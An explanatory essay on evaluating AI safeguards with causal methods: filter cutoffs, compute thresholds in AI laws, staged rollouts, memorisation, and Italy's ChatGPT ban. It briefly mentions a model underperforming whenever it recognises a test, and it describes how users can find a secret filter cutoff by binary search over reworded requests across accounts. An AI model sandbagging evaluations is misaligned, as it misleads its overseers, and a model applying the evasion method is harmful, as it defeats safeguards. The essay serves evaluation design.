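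Gerard and colleagues object that the donut estimates an effect for a population that may not exist, namely the people who would be at the cutoff if nobody could sort. The later paper, which Rothe also co-wrote, is less critical of the method and accepts that the comparison can be a useful warning sign, even if nobody believes the donut estimate. That seems the better use for a chat service, because persistent users can probably change their scores a lot.

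### Making the cutoff harder to aim at

If a service hasn't yet introduced its filter, the simplest precaution is to keep the cutoff secret, which is better than repairing the data afterwards. Traffic police often do this. Ferro (2026) studies speed cameras in Bogotá where the speed that triggers a ticket differs from the posted limit and is unknown to drivers. A driver can slow down for a visible camera but can't aim for the fastest speed that escapes a ticket.

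Secrecy stops people who use a service only once or twice, or who don't care enough to experiment, but a patient person can get around it. Suppose an attacker writes 100 versions of a request, ordered from vague to explicit, and the score rises along the list. They try the middle one, discard half the list depending on whether it gets through, and repeat. About seven attempts are enough to find the most explicit version that the filter allows. Spreading the attempts across several accounts would hide the pattern, and people can share what they find.

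People also learn about the rule from being treated. Dušek and Traxler (2020), in *Learning from Law Enforcement*, analysed speed-camera records covering more than a million cars over several years. After drivers received a ticket, their rate of speeding fell by a third and reoffending by 70%, while a higher fine had little additional effect. Dušek and Traxler interpret this as learning from enforcement. A driver's speeds after a ticket are therefore a response to it, which is one more reason for a chat service to rely on the score of a user's first request.

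Honest users bear most of the harm from secrecy. A chemistry student whose homework question is blocked can't tell what to change and has little basis for an appeal. Secrecy also suits company filters better than laws, because developers have to know their legal duties.

A second score, hidden from the evaluated party, helps protect estimates when the first score has to be public. A regulator could let developers practise on a published safety test as often as they like, but use a private test with new questions, run only once, to decide who needs an audit. This stops developers from passing by repeated attempts, and models from passing by using published answers. It would not stop a model from performing below its ability whenever it recognises that it is being tested. The regulator also has to write new questions for every round, check that they measure the same risk as the public ones,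 and prevent leaks. For a chat filter the protection is weaker, because every block reveals something about the hidden score.

Analysts can also protect estimates by using a score from before anyone knew about the rule. Suppose a service announces in March that it will apply extra checks to every account whose first request in February scored 0.80 or more. Attackers can't go back and reword that request, but they can open a new account, so the analyst also has to count what people do on linked accounts.

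Treating people according to their February scores protects only the first round, and only if the plan doesn't leak. New users have no February score, and the old scores predict risk less well each month. If the service later switches to current scores, the February score can still be used in a fuzzy design, but a weaker one, because crossing the old cutoff changes the chance of a check by less.

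The strongest protection is to draw the cutoff at random. For each user, the service could score the first request, then pick a random number between 0.70 and 0.90 and block the request if its score is at least that number. Because the cutoff is drawn after scoring, nobody can adjust a score to fall on a chosen side of it. A request that scores 0.75 has a 25% chance of being blocked, and one that scores 0.85 has a 75% chance. Among requests with the same score, chance alone determines which are blocked, so the analyst can compare blocked and unblocked users at that score. This is a randomised trial for borderline cases. It doesn't require fitting straight lines or assuming continuity, and it gives an estimate for every part of the band.

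People who know about the band can still reword their requests to score below 0.70, which guarantees an answer. This changes who is left in the band, but the comparison among those who remain is still fair.

The drawback is that a quarter of requests scoring 0.85 are answered when a fixed cutoff of 0.80 would have blocked them, and a quarter of those scoring 0.75 are blocked unnecessarily. A service that considers 0.85 seriously dangerous would have to use a narrower band. It should also avoid drawing a new number for every attempt. At a score of 0.80, each attempt has an even chance of getting through, so someone who sends the same request five times has a 97% chance of getting through at least once. If each user keeps one number, repeating a request doesn't help. But the user can then search for their own cutoff as they would for any other secret cutoff, so the analysis should still use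 only first requests.

### The effect of having the line at all

With a secret random cutoff, evaluators can estimate how a block affects the person who receives it, but not how the filter affects people who change their behaviour because they know it exists. The jump at an ordinary cutoff also leaves out this second effect, which is deterrence in its broadest sense.

Suppose that without any filter, users who would end up near the cutoff send an average of 0.50 dangerous requests over the following month. The service then announces a filter. The invented averages below show two ways users might react.

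| | Users become careful | Users feel provoked |
|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Filter, just below the cutoff | 0.40 | 0.65 |
| Filter, just above the cutoff | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| Jump at the cutoff | −0.10 | −0.10 |
| Change compared with no filter, just above | −0.20 | +0.05 |

The jump is the same in both cases, but in one the filter prevents twice as much misuse as the jump suggests, and in the other it causes additional misuse. More data from the same service would not help, because the missing information is what users would do without a filter.

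The speeding results also have this limitation. The 70% fall is for drivers who received a ticket, and does not measure how many others slow down because of the cameras. Ferro separates speeding at the camera sites from speeding and crashes elsewhere, because drivers can easily see the cameras and may slow down only there. A chat service would need a similar distinction, since users who behave well on a filtered service may take their dangerous requests to another one.

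Imai and colleagues estimate the two effects separately in the Malawian scholarship experiment described earlier. The offer was assigned at random. Students took the exam that determined who won the scholarship in June 2015, and the later outcome was a test in March 2016. Within the offer group, the jump in that outcome at the cutoff gives the effect of receiving the money.

To find the effect of having the line there, Imai and colleagues look at students in the offer group who narrowly missed the award. They got no money, and neither did anyone in the control group, so a difference between them and comparable control students must come from the target. Students with the same exam score are not comparable, however, because the target may have changed how hard people studied. Imai and colleagues therefore match students by rank. The cutoff was at about the 89th percentile of the offer group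 in their analysis, so they compare students just below it with control students at the 89th percentile:

$$\theta = E[Y \mid \text{just below the cutoff, offer}] - E[Y \mid \text{same rank, no offer}].$$

Adding $\theta$ to the jump at the cutoff gives the total effect of the policy on students at that rank. The estimates below are on the study's test-score scale, with 95% intervals in brackets.

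| Effect at the cutoff | Sixth grade | Fifth grade |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving the money | 0.42 (0.60 to 3.02) | 0.18 (−1.16 to 0.72) |
| Having the target | −1.11 (−2.67 to −1.32) | 0.14 (−0.60 to 1.13) |
| Total | −0.69 (−1.26 to 0.89) | 0.33 (−0.42 to 0.50) |

In sixth grade, the scholarship's total effect is negative, although the scholarship would look worthwhile from the jump alone. Other results fit the explanation that the target discouraged students. The target's negative effect also appears at the 40th and 80th percentiles, and the original researchers found that students reported less motivation to study, except those who were already doing well.

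The estimates are not robust. The intervals include a correction for bias, which in sixth grade is so large that the estimates for the money and for the target both lie outside their intervals. With another standard choice of bandwidth, the interval for the money runs from −1.01 to 1.73, so the money may have had no effect. The target's effect remains negative with either bandwidth, but the interval for the total includes zero with both. In fifth grade, none of the estimates is clearly different from zero. The study is therefore better evidence that the two effects can have opposite signs than of how large either was in Malawi.

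The comparison by rank also assumes rank invariance, which means that the target may raise or lower scores but does not change the order of the students. Luck on the day of the exam makes this doubtful, so Imai and colleagues also try a weaker version. It allows students to change places, but assumes that those at the cutoff would have had the same rank on average without the offer, and that a student's rank without the offer captures everything about their rank that matters for the later test. In sixth grade, this gives a range of −1.50 to −1.07 for the target's effect.

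A chat filter would probably violate both versions. Determined users reword their requests and fall in the ranking, while casual users keep their wording and rise above them. Each rank then contains a different mix of people than it would without the filter, and how far someone has fallen is evidence of their intent.

Estimating the filter's overall effect requires no ranks. If a service announced the filter in some randomly chosen regions and not in others, the difference in average misuse between them would include the effects of blocking, deterrence and any provocation. The service would have to limit contact between the regions. It would also have to measure actual misuse instead of scores, because rewording lowers scores without making anyone safer. The jump at the cutoff would then help explain the result. For instance, a large overall effect with a small jump would suggest that the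 filter works mainly because people know about it.

Without such an experiment, deterrence also makes it harder to predict the effect of moving the service's cutoff. *Safe Policy Learning under Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Zhang, Ben-Michael and Imai, 2022) developed a method for choosing a new cutoff from data collected under the old one. The method bounds how far average outcomes can curve away from a straight line, then picks the cutoff with the best worst-case result. This limits the probability that the new cutoff does worse than the old one.

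The guarantee assumes what Zhang and colleagues call policy invariance, which means that the outcome depends on whether someone is treated and not on where the cutoff is. This assumption is reasonable when people can't change their scores in response to the rule. But if a filter's published cutoff were lowered from 0.80 to 0.75, some users who now keep their scores at 0.79 would keep them at 0.74 instead, so the old data would overstate how many of these users the new cutoff would catch.

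## Can legal and company thresholds for AI models serve as natural experiments?

A legal threshold for AI models sorts a few dozen models from a handful of companies, whereas a chat filter sorts millions of requests. The threshold is usually based on training compute, which Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, define as the total number of operations needed to train a model. They calculate that an Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, can perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week. It would take 5,300 of these chips ten weeks to reach 10²⁵ operations, the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Three American states have set their threshold at 10²⁶, which would require ten times as many chips over the same period.

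In principle, these laws suit a regression discontinuity design well. Compute is the running variable, the cutoff is stated in the law, and a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations is presumably very similar to one trained with 1.1 × 10²⁶.

### The lines and their status

| Law | Line | What starts there | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | Model evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reports, cybersecurity | Duties apply since August 2025 |
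| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations | Transparency and incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
| | plus $500 million annual revenue | A published safety framework | |
| New York RAISE Act | Same two lines | Similar duties, with faster incident reports | Applies from January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same two lines | Similar duties, plus a yearly independent audit above the revenue line | Signed July 2026, audits from 2028 |

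Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models* confirms that New York's final thresholds match California's. The two Illinois thresholds come from the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a version of the bill that predates the governor's signature. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a law firm's summary of the final act, the audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Neither California nor New York requires such audits.

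No equivalent federal law exists. A 2023 executive order required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but the government has since revoked it. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, would use the same threshold. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the bill's sponsors are rewriting it so that stronger state laws would remain in force. Keith (2026) notes in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* that Congress had still not passed a comprehensive AI law in early December 2026.

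Because the three states use the same thresholds, a jump in outcomes at $500 million in 2028 would reflect both Illinois's audits and the safety frameworks that all three states require.

Crossing the EU's threshold only creates a presumption that a model poses systemic risk, and the European Commission can also designate models below it. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could do so for ESM3, a biological model trained with about 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the threshold. Because the threshold does not fully determine which models are classified as posing systemic risk, the design would be fuzzy, which is manageable with thousands of cases but not with ten.

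### Few models near any line

*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) put the number of publicly available models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations at about 30 in April 2025, including 2 above 10²⁶. Its median forecasts for the end of 2028 are 165 and 81, which leaves roughly 84 models between the two thresholds. If these were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, only about eight would be within 25% above the lower threshold. That is far too few for a density test, let alone for estimating the law's effect on rare outcomes such as serious incidents.

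Those eight models would also come from different years. GPT-4, which outsiders estimate took about 2.2 × 10²⁵ operations to train, was among the most capable models in 2023. Compute for the largest training runs is growing about fourfold a year, so a 2028 model with the same compute would be modest by the standards of its year. It would also be built with better methods and face different attackers.

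The revenue threshold is no better suited to a natural experiment. The state laws set it at $500 million in the previous calendar year, so each developer supplies only one figure a year. A company whose revenue doubles annually has only about a 12% chance of ever reporting a figure between $480 million and $520 million. Developers can also easily shift some revenue from one year to the next, for instance by sending an invoice in January instead of December. They can't avoid the threshold by moving sales to a sister company, though, because the laws count affiliates' revenue.

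### Scores that outsiders have to guess

*Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) found that most well-known commercial models had no published compute figure, so outsiders have to estimate it from clues such as the number of chips and the length of training. If these estimates are typically off by a factor of two, a model trained with 8 × 10²⁴ operations has a 37% chance of being estimated above 10²⁵. Such errors would turn a sharp jump at the true threshold into a gentle slope in the estimated data, and the analyst may well conclude that the law has no effect.

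Regulators are in a better position because developers have to know their own figures. But *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that existing regimes rely on self-reported compute, with no independent technical check. A developer near the threshold therefore has some control over its reported compute even after training has finished.

Even an honest developer has to choose what to count as training compute. Heim and Koessler note that there is no standard method for measuring it, and they would count only the main training run. The EU's legislators suggested including synthetic data generation and later fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, specialised set of data. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* counts fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. Heim and Koessler thought in 2024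 that the details of measurement were not critical, because compute was growing so fast. That is reasonable for a regulator, for whom an error of a factor of two amounts to about six months of growth, but the same error is too large for a comparison of models within 25% of a threshold.

### Duties that follow the developer

The state laws require a basic transparency report for each new frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. But the safety framework covers the whole company, and the Illinois audit checks the company's compliance with its duties. A developer that improves its security for a model trained with 1.1 × 10²⁶ operations will probably use the same staff and systems to protect its smaller models. Comparing its models on either side of the threshold would then show little difference, even if the law had made all of them safer. Comparing developers avoids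 this spillover but leaves perhaps a dozen units instead of 81.

Developers also prepare before they have to. A developer that has just trained a model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations probably expects its next model to be well above 10²⁶, so it has reason to hire a safety team early. Companies just below the threshold may therefore already behave like those above it. New York's governor first signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, a year before it applies, and The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state opened its registration portal ahead of the January 2027 deadline. According to the act's findings, the major developers had already voluntarily adopted published frameworks. If nearly every developer near the threshold has a framework anyway, crossing it hardly changes the treatment, and the law's effect on safety at the threshold will be close to zero even if frameworks work.

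The outcome data are an even more basic problem. New York requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, but a developer that has only trained smaller models has no such duty. The Illinois bill encourages reports about smaller models but doesn't require them. Recorded incidents could therefore jump at 10²⁶, where mandatory reporting begins, even if the laws prevented some incidents. New York also exempts individual reports from its public records law and will publish only anonymised totals, so outside researchers could not easily tell which incidents involved models close to the threshold. A usable study would instead need a uniform measure, such as how often a model complies with a fixed set of dangerous requests.

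### Capability that the compute count omits

A compute threshold separates models by risk only to the extent that compute predicts what they can do. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) examines four ways to make a model more capable that the US executive order and the EU AI Act may not fully count: fine-tuning, building a new model with help from an old one, enlarging an existing model, and using more compute when the model answers a question. The paper cites legal scholar Sandra Wachter's warning that a threshold gives developers a reason to stay below it without making their models less dangerous.

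The New York law and the Illinois bill deal with part of this by counting modifications to an earlier model, but they don't count computation after training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) finds the same omission in the EU Act and in Britain's emerging rules. It argues that models now gain so much capability when people use them that training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier. Heim and Koessler had argued that compute thresholds are hard to circumvent, because cutting compute generally makes a model less capable and so less risky. Both can be right about different developers, since a developer who trains a smaller model loses capability unless they make up for it by other means.

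The second kind of developer would bias an evaluation. Like the determined users who reword their requests, these developers would add risky cases just below the threshold, and evaluators would mistake the difference caused by this avoidance for an effect of the law.

### What a cluster below the line would prove

Suppose that in 2028 there are 14 models trained with between 8 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations, and only 4 with between 10²⁶ and 1.25 × 10²⁶. If each model were equally likely to fall on either side, a split at least that uneven would occur about 3% of the time. This would be some evidence of bunching, but the law might not be the cause, because developers may like to plan in round numbers and outsiders may round their estimates. An analyst should check whether models also clustered below 10²⁶ before any law used that figure, or cluster below round numbers that have no legal meaning.

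Even if the law did cause the cluster, counting the models would not show whether avoidance had made anyone less safe. Researchers would have to test the models' capabilities. Fourteen smaller and weaker models could be a benefit of the law, though perhaps an unintended one, but if the models were as capable as those above the threshold, the law would have failed to cover them.

The absence of a cluster would also be hard to interpret. The state laws define a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A company that has done so keeps that status even if its next model is smaller, although it avoids a transparency report for that model. Companies that have never crossed the line therefore have the most incentive to stay below it. In the EU, the heavier duties depend on having a model with systemic risk, so a company can have a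 reason to keep each new model below the line.

Compute can also fall for reasons unrelated to law. In September 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI training, concluded that OpenAI had probably used less training compute for GPT-5 than for its predecessor, GPT-4.5. Epoch attributed this to OpenAI finding better returns in additional training after the main run, which it applied to a smaller model. California's governor signed SB 53 in the same month. Someone looking only at the dates and compute estimates could easily mistake this change of technique for an attempt to avoid the law.

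The Nvidia A800 chip is a much clearer case. In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that had both high processing power and a connection speed to other chips of at least 600 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Within weeks, Reuters reported that Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but a connection speed of 400 gigabytes per second. Nvidia told Reuters that the new chip met the government's test and could not be programmed to exceed it. The product, its timing and the company's statement all suggest that Nvidia reduced the connection speed because of the rule.

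A search for bunching just below the limit of 600 would have missed the A800, because its connection was a third slower than that. The convincing evidence was that Nvidia had changed the restricted feature and left the other one alone. For AI models, the corresponding evidence would be internal plans showing that a developer reduced the size of a training run because of a legal threshold, but an outsider with a histogram of compute estimates doesn't have those plans.

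### Company capability levels

Developers also set their own thresholds, based on what a model can do. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable unless mitigated. OpenAI's framework, for example, has a "High" level for biological and chemical capability, which a model reaches if it could meaningfully help a novice cause severe harm. These levels relate more directly to risk than compute does, so comparing models just above and below one of them might seem more promising.

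But the levels rarely depend on a single score. When OpenAI released ChatGPT agent in July 2025, it treated the model as High in this area as a precaution, while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. People made the decision by weighing several tests and expert opinions, and no single number would have settled it.

This is probably good safety practice. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) advises developers to build in margins of safety and to err on the side of safety when evidence is limited. But the practice is bad for causal inference, because developers give early safeguards to the models that worry them most, which is the same confounding as with the blocked chat users. A fuzzy design could in principle deal with this discretion, but it would need a recorded score and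 many more models than any company releases.

Several safeguards also start together. With ChatGPT agent, OpenAI combined training to refuse dangerous requests, always-on automatic monitors, and enforcement against users who broke the rules. A before-and-after difference in misuse could come from any of these, or from the new product's greater capabilities. As with the chat service's block and warning, separating the safeguards' effects would require starting them at different levels, which the company may reasonably refuse to do if it believes the danger is real.

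### Useful lines for regulators

Compute thresholds are still worth keeping. Heim and Koessler recommend them as a first filter for deciding which models deserve a closer look, and would usually leave the choice of safeguards to later evaluations of each model. Compute suits this purpose because developers can estimate it before training starts, it is easy to calculate, and companies that rent out computing power could verify it without seeing the model. Training cost also rises with compute, so a threshold spares small developers who can't afford large training runs.

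Researchers want a cutoff with many nearly identical models on both sides, whereas regulators are happy with one where few models are close enough to dispute and those on one side clearly pose more risk. The $500 million revenue threshold may work well for regulators because most companies that can afford 10²⁶ operations probably have revenue far above it.

Computing thresholds also have weaknesses as policy. California's governor vetoed a bill in 2024, questioning whether regulation should depend on cost and the number of computations, but a year later he signed a law that uses a threshold of 10²⁶ operations. A fixed threshold covers more models every year as computing gets cheaper, while better methods let developers get more capability from less computing. The European Commission can change its threshold for such reasons. Each change would leave researchers with fewer models under any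 one version of the rule.

A state that wants to know whether audits work could learn more from variation among the developers it already covers. For instance, Illinois could randomly select which of a developer's safeguards an auditor tests in depth each year, then compare how those safeguards and the others perform in a later test. The selection would have to stay secret until the audit began, or developers would prepare the chosen safeguards in advance.

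## What can be learned when a safeguard changes at a known date or for some models only?

Many safeguards have no cutoff. For example, a developer may retrain a model to refuse more requests, or switch on a new filter for everybody on the same day. An analyst can still compare outcomes before and after the change. If the developer left another of its models unchanged, the analyst can also compare the two models.

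Suppose a company adds a new safeguard to one of its chat models, A, on 1 June and leaves another, B, unchanged. Each month, graders check a random sample of each model's replies in real conversations. Between May and August, the share of harmful replies falls from 12% to 5% for model A and from 10% to 7% for model B. To find the safeguard's effect, the analyst has to estimate what model A's August rate would have been without it.

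### Predicting August without the safeguard

A before-and-after comparison predicts that the rate would have stayed at May's 12% without the change, so the estimated effect is a fall of 7 percentage points. This estimate is correct only if nothing else would have changed the rate over the summer. Wilder and Zhou treat this comparison as the simplest of a family of designs called event studies. The choice among the other designs depends on how many untreated groups the analyst has. An interrupted time series uses none, difference-in-differences uses one, and a synthetic control uses many.

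An interrupted time series extends the trend from before the safeguard and compares it with what happened afterwards. Suppose model A's rate was 13.5% in February, 13% in March, 12.5% in April and 12% in May. At half a point a month, it should have fallen to 10.5% by August without the safeguard. The actual August rate was 5%, so the estimated effect is −5.5 points. The design assumes that the trend would have continued, and four months are barely enough to establish a trend. It also can't separate the safeguard's effect from that of anything else that happened in June, such as the closure of a forum where people shared jailbreaks.

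Difference-in-differences deals with the forum by using model B, whose users lost it too. Model B's rate fell by 3 points without a safeguard, so the analyst assumes that model A's would have fallen by 3 points as well, to 9%. The estimate is

$$(5 - 12) - (7 - 10) = -7 - (-3) = -4 \text{ points}.$$

The subtraction removes anything that changed both models equally. It also removes permanent differences between them, such as model B's lower starting rate.

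If several models went without the safeguard, the analyst can build a synthetic control, which is a weighted average of untreated models that closely followed the treated one before the change. Suppose model B's rate fell by half a point a month, from 11.5% in February to 10% in May, and model C's was six points higher in each of those months. An average weighted two thirds to model B and one third to model C then matches model A exactly in all four months. If model C's rate was 10% in August, the weighted average is 8% and the estimated effect is −3 points. The analyst assumes that a combination that followed model A before June would have kept following it afterwards if the safeguard had not been added. This is more believable after a close match over two years than over four months, because some combination of models might match four months by accident.

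| Design | Model A's predicted rate in August without the safeguard | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Before-and-after comparison | 12% | −7 points |
| Interrupted time series | 10.5% | −5.5 points |
| Difference-in-differences with model B | 9% | −4 points |
| Synthetic control from models B and C | 8% | −3 points |

The last two estimates differ because model C, which had the highest rate, also improved most over the summer. If models with higher rates generally improve more, model B alone is a poor comparison for model A.

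Analysts often check whether chance could explain an estimate by repeating the synthetic control analysis on each untreated model, as though it had received the safeguard. With nine untreated models, model A would show the largest effect of the ten by chance one time in ten. Grading a million more replies would make each monthly rate more precise, but it would not lower that probability, because there would still be only ten models.

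### Parallel trends

Difference-in-differences relies on parallel trends, the assumption that both models would have changed equally without the safeguard:

$$E[Y_0^{\text{Aug}} - Y_0^{\text{May}} \mid A] = E[Y_0^{\text{Aug}} - Y_0^{\text{May}} \mid B].$$

Any error in the assumed change without the safeguard biases the estimate by the same amount. If model A's rate would have fallen by 4 points without the safeguard, rather than the assumed 3, the true effect is −3 points and the estimate of −4 is off by one point.

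The assumption also depends on the scale. Model B's rate fell by 3 points, which is 30% of its starting rate. If model A's rate had also fallen by 30%, it would have reached 8.4%, and the effect would be −3.4 points. Models that start at different rates can't change by the same number of points and also by the same percentage, so the analyst has to choose a scale, preferably before seeing the results. If the forum's closure removed a fixed share of each model's attackers, percentages would make more sense.

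The usual check is a placebo test on an earlier period. From February to May, both models' rates fell by 1.5 points, so the test gives an estimate of zero. This supports the assumption but doesn't prove it, because something might have affected only one of the models over the summer. The test is also weak when the data are noisy, because even a large difference in trends may not be statistically significant.

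### Rollouts in stages

Companies often introduce a safeguard in one model after another. This gives the analyst several dates to study, but it can produce a wrong estimate even when trends are parallel. Suppose 10% of replies from each of the two models below would be harmful without the safeguard. The safeguard cuts the rate by 3 percentage points in its first quarter and by 7 points in its second, because engineers keep updating it to cover new attacks.

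| | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, safeguard from the second quarter | 10% | 7% | 3% |
| Model B, safeguard from the third quarter | 10% | 10% | 7% |

In the second quarter, model B is a good control for model A, and the estimate is the correct −3 points. But if the analyst uses model A as the control for model B in the third quarter, the estimate is model B's change minus model A's, −3 − (−4), or +1 point. The safeguard appears to make model B worse because the calculation subtracts model A's continuing improvement as if it were a trend both models shared. If the effect on model A had stayed at 3 points, its rate would not have changed in the third quarter and the estimate would have been correct.

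A standard regression that adjusts for each model's average level and for each quarter can include such comparisons in its result without showing them. Evaluators can avoid this by using only models that have not yet received the safeguard, or never will, as controls. In this example, no such models remain in the third quarter, so a company that wants to know the longer-term effect would have to leave one model without the safeguard for longer.

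### What a model remembers of its training texts

*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) studies how much training on a text improves a language model's ability to predict that text. This effect, called memorisation, matters for privacy and copyright because models can reproduce passages from their training data. The treatment is staggered within a single training run, because the model trains on its texts in batches, some earlier than others.

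They used Pythia, a family of eight open models with between 70 million and 12 billion parameters. Its developers had published the training data in order, along with a copy of each model after every 1,000 training steps. Lesci and colleagues took 14,300 texts from the training data and 2,000 held-out texts that the models never trained on, and measured each text's log-probability at 96 points in the first pass through the data. For texts that the model trained on at step $g$, the estimated memorisation at a later step $c$ is

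$$\hat{\tau}_{g,c} = \big(\bar{Y}_c(g) - \bar{Y}_{g-1}(g)\big) - \big(\bar{Y}_c(\infty) - \bar{Y}_{g-1}(\infty)\big),$$

where $\bar{Y}$ is the average log-probability and $\infty$ marks the held-out texts. The left-hand bracket is the improvement on the trained texts since just before the model saw them. The right-hand bracket is the improvement on the held-out texts over the same steps, which comes from the model getting better at language in general. Because every batch is compared with texts that the model never trained on, the problem with already-treated controls does not arise. Lesci and colleagues took this approach from the economists Callaway and Sant'Anna.

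Parallel trends are more believable here than in almost any study of people, because the developers shuffled the texts before training. The held-out texts could even be harder to predict, as long as the model would have improved on both sets at the same rate had it trained on neither. The method also assumes no anticipation, meaning that training on a text has no effect before it happens. A near-copy in an earlier batch could violate this assumption, but the researchers chose models trained on deduplicated data, which reduces the risk.

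Larger models memorised more and for longer, while the smallest showed no lasting memorisation. On average, the effect levelled off about 25,000 steps after the model saw a text. By the end of the first pass, after 95,000 steps, many batches no longer had a detectable effect, and memorisation was strongest for the most recent ones. Lesci and colleagues conclude that if a developer needs to train on a text but doesn't want the model to memorise it, the text should come early in training. The evidence for this is fairly good because the order of the texts was effectively random. However, a higher log-probability doesn't mean the model will reproduce the text when prompted.

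Results from a model with 410 million parameters also predicted the pattern in the one with 12 billion. If this holds for much larger models, a developer could test the order of its training data on a small model before paying for a large run.

### Several changes in one release

Developers rarely release a safeguard by itself. If model A received a new filter and was retrained on the same day, all four designs estimate the combined effect of the two changes.

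The developer can often separate them with fixed test prompts, by running the old and new models with and without the filter. Suppose the shares of harmful replies are as follows:

| | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 12% | 6% |
| New model | 9% | 5% |

The release moved users from the top left of the table to the bottom right, where the rate is 7 points lower. The filter lowers the old model's rate by 6 points but the new model's by only 4, because retraining has already prevented some of the replies that the filter would have caught. The 4-point effect is the relevant one for deciding whether to keep the filter, since nobody will go back to the old model. To learn how each change affects users' later behaviour, the company would have to release the two changes far enough apart to see the effect of the first before the second begins.

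### Safeguards that follow a bad month

Companies often add a safeguard because something has gone wrong, and regression to the mean then makes even a useless one look effective. Suppose a model's monthly rate of harmful replies varies by chance, following a normal distribution with a mean of 10% and a standard deviation of 1 point, and the company adds a safeguard after any month above 12%. Such months average about 12.4%. The next month's expected rate is 10% even if the safeguard does nothing, so a useless safeguard appears to remove about 2.4 points.

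When an unusually bad month prompts a safeguard, the rate may fall afterwards even if the safeguard does nothing. A control model doesn't correct for this if its own month was ordinary, because its rate wouldn't be expected to fall. The analyst can instead leave out the month that triggered the decision and use the average of several earlier months as the baseline. However, if the bad month came from a new kind of attack that people would have kept using, leaving it out understates the safeguard's benefit.

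If a company applies the same written rule to many products, the analyst can do better by comparing products slightly above 12% with products slightly below, as in a regression discontinuity. Both groups have just had a bad month, so regression to the mean should affect them about equally.

### Users who switch models

When model A becomes stricter, some users will move to model B. This lowers model A's rate of harmful replies and raises model B's, so difference-in-differences counts the same harmful replies twice. Suppose the two models handle equal traffic, and the users who switch in June account for harmful replies equal to 1% of each model's total replies. Ignoring the small change in traffic, both models would have had a rate of 6% in August if nobody had switched. Model A's rate would then have fallen by 6 points and model B's by 4. The estimate would have been −2 points instead of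 −4, so half of the apparent effect comes from users switching models.

The company can correct for users switching models by grouping them according to the model they used in May and counting the harmful replies they receive from either model afterwards. Users who leave model A for the other model still count in model A's group. This method requires linked accounts and misses people who leave for a competitor.

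### Italy's ban on ChatGPT

Researchers who studied Italy's ban on ChatGPT had to deal with both switching and outright evasion. The Italian data protection authority blocked the service at the end of March 2023 over privacy concerns, and access returned on 28 April. The studies measured how much the ban hindered programmers, rather than how much it protected privacy. They all used public records from GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code.

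Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023), in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, compared Italian users with users in Austria and France, about 8,000 people in total. On the first two working days of the ban, Italians who listed an employer or other organisation were 1.2 percentage points less likely to publish a software release, a drop of half from the usual rate of 2.4%. The effect then disappeared. This group showed no significant change on the other three measures of activity, and users without an organisation showed none on any measure.

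A year later, the same researchers replaced that version with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024), and reached a different conclusion. The new study used over 36,000 people, added Spain to the controls, and compared four working days before the ban with four during it. Overall output did not change significantly. Among people who had joined GitHub since 2017, the chance of recording any output on a given day rose by about 2 percentage points from 23%. One explanation they discuss is that inexperienced programmers had been losing time on ChatGPT's mistakes.

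To check this result, Kreitmeir and Raschky compared the countries before the ban and found no significant differences. They also repeated the analysis with false start dates for the ban, one a week earlier and one just before Easter 2022, and found mostly small effects. The rise in output was less convincing after they corrected for the number of outcomes tested, with p-values between 0.085 and 0.18 for three definitions of output. Project owners also accepted a larger share of inexperienced users' code changes, and this increase remained clearly significant after the correction.

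Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, found the opposite for inexperienced programmers. They followed 88,022 people in Italy, France and Portugal over 16 weeks, matching Italians with similar users elsewhere. During the ban, productivity fell by 6.4% overall and by 15.2% among the quarter of users who had joined GitHub most recently. They suggest that the shorter study missed effects that take weeks to appear. This can't be the whole explanation, because their own estimate already shows a fall of about 8% in the first week. The studies also used different control countries, outcomes and samples, and their results don't show which of these differences matter.

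The weeks before the ban give another reason for caution about the 6.4%. Bonabi and colleagues found no significant difference in trends over this period and took this as support for parallel trends. But compared with the control countries, Italian productivity was 6.0% higher eight weeks before the ban and 6.6% higher seven weeks before it than in the last week before the ban, differences about as large as the estimated effect. A straight line through the eight weekly estimates, extended into the ban, would put Italian productivity almost 5% below its level in the last week before the ban, which is about where it was during the ban. However, productivity recovered once access returned, which a steady decline would not explain. The ban probably did reduce output, but the size of the effect is less certain than the significance test suggests.

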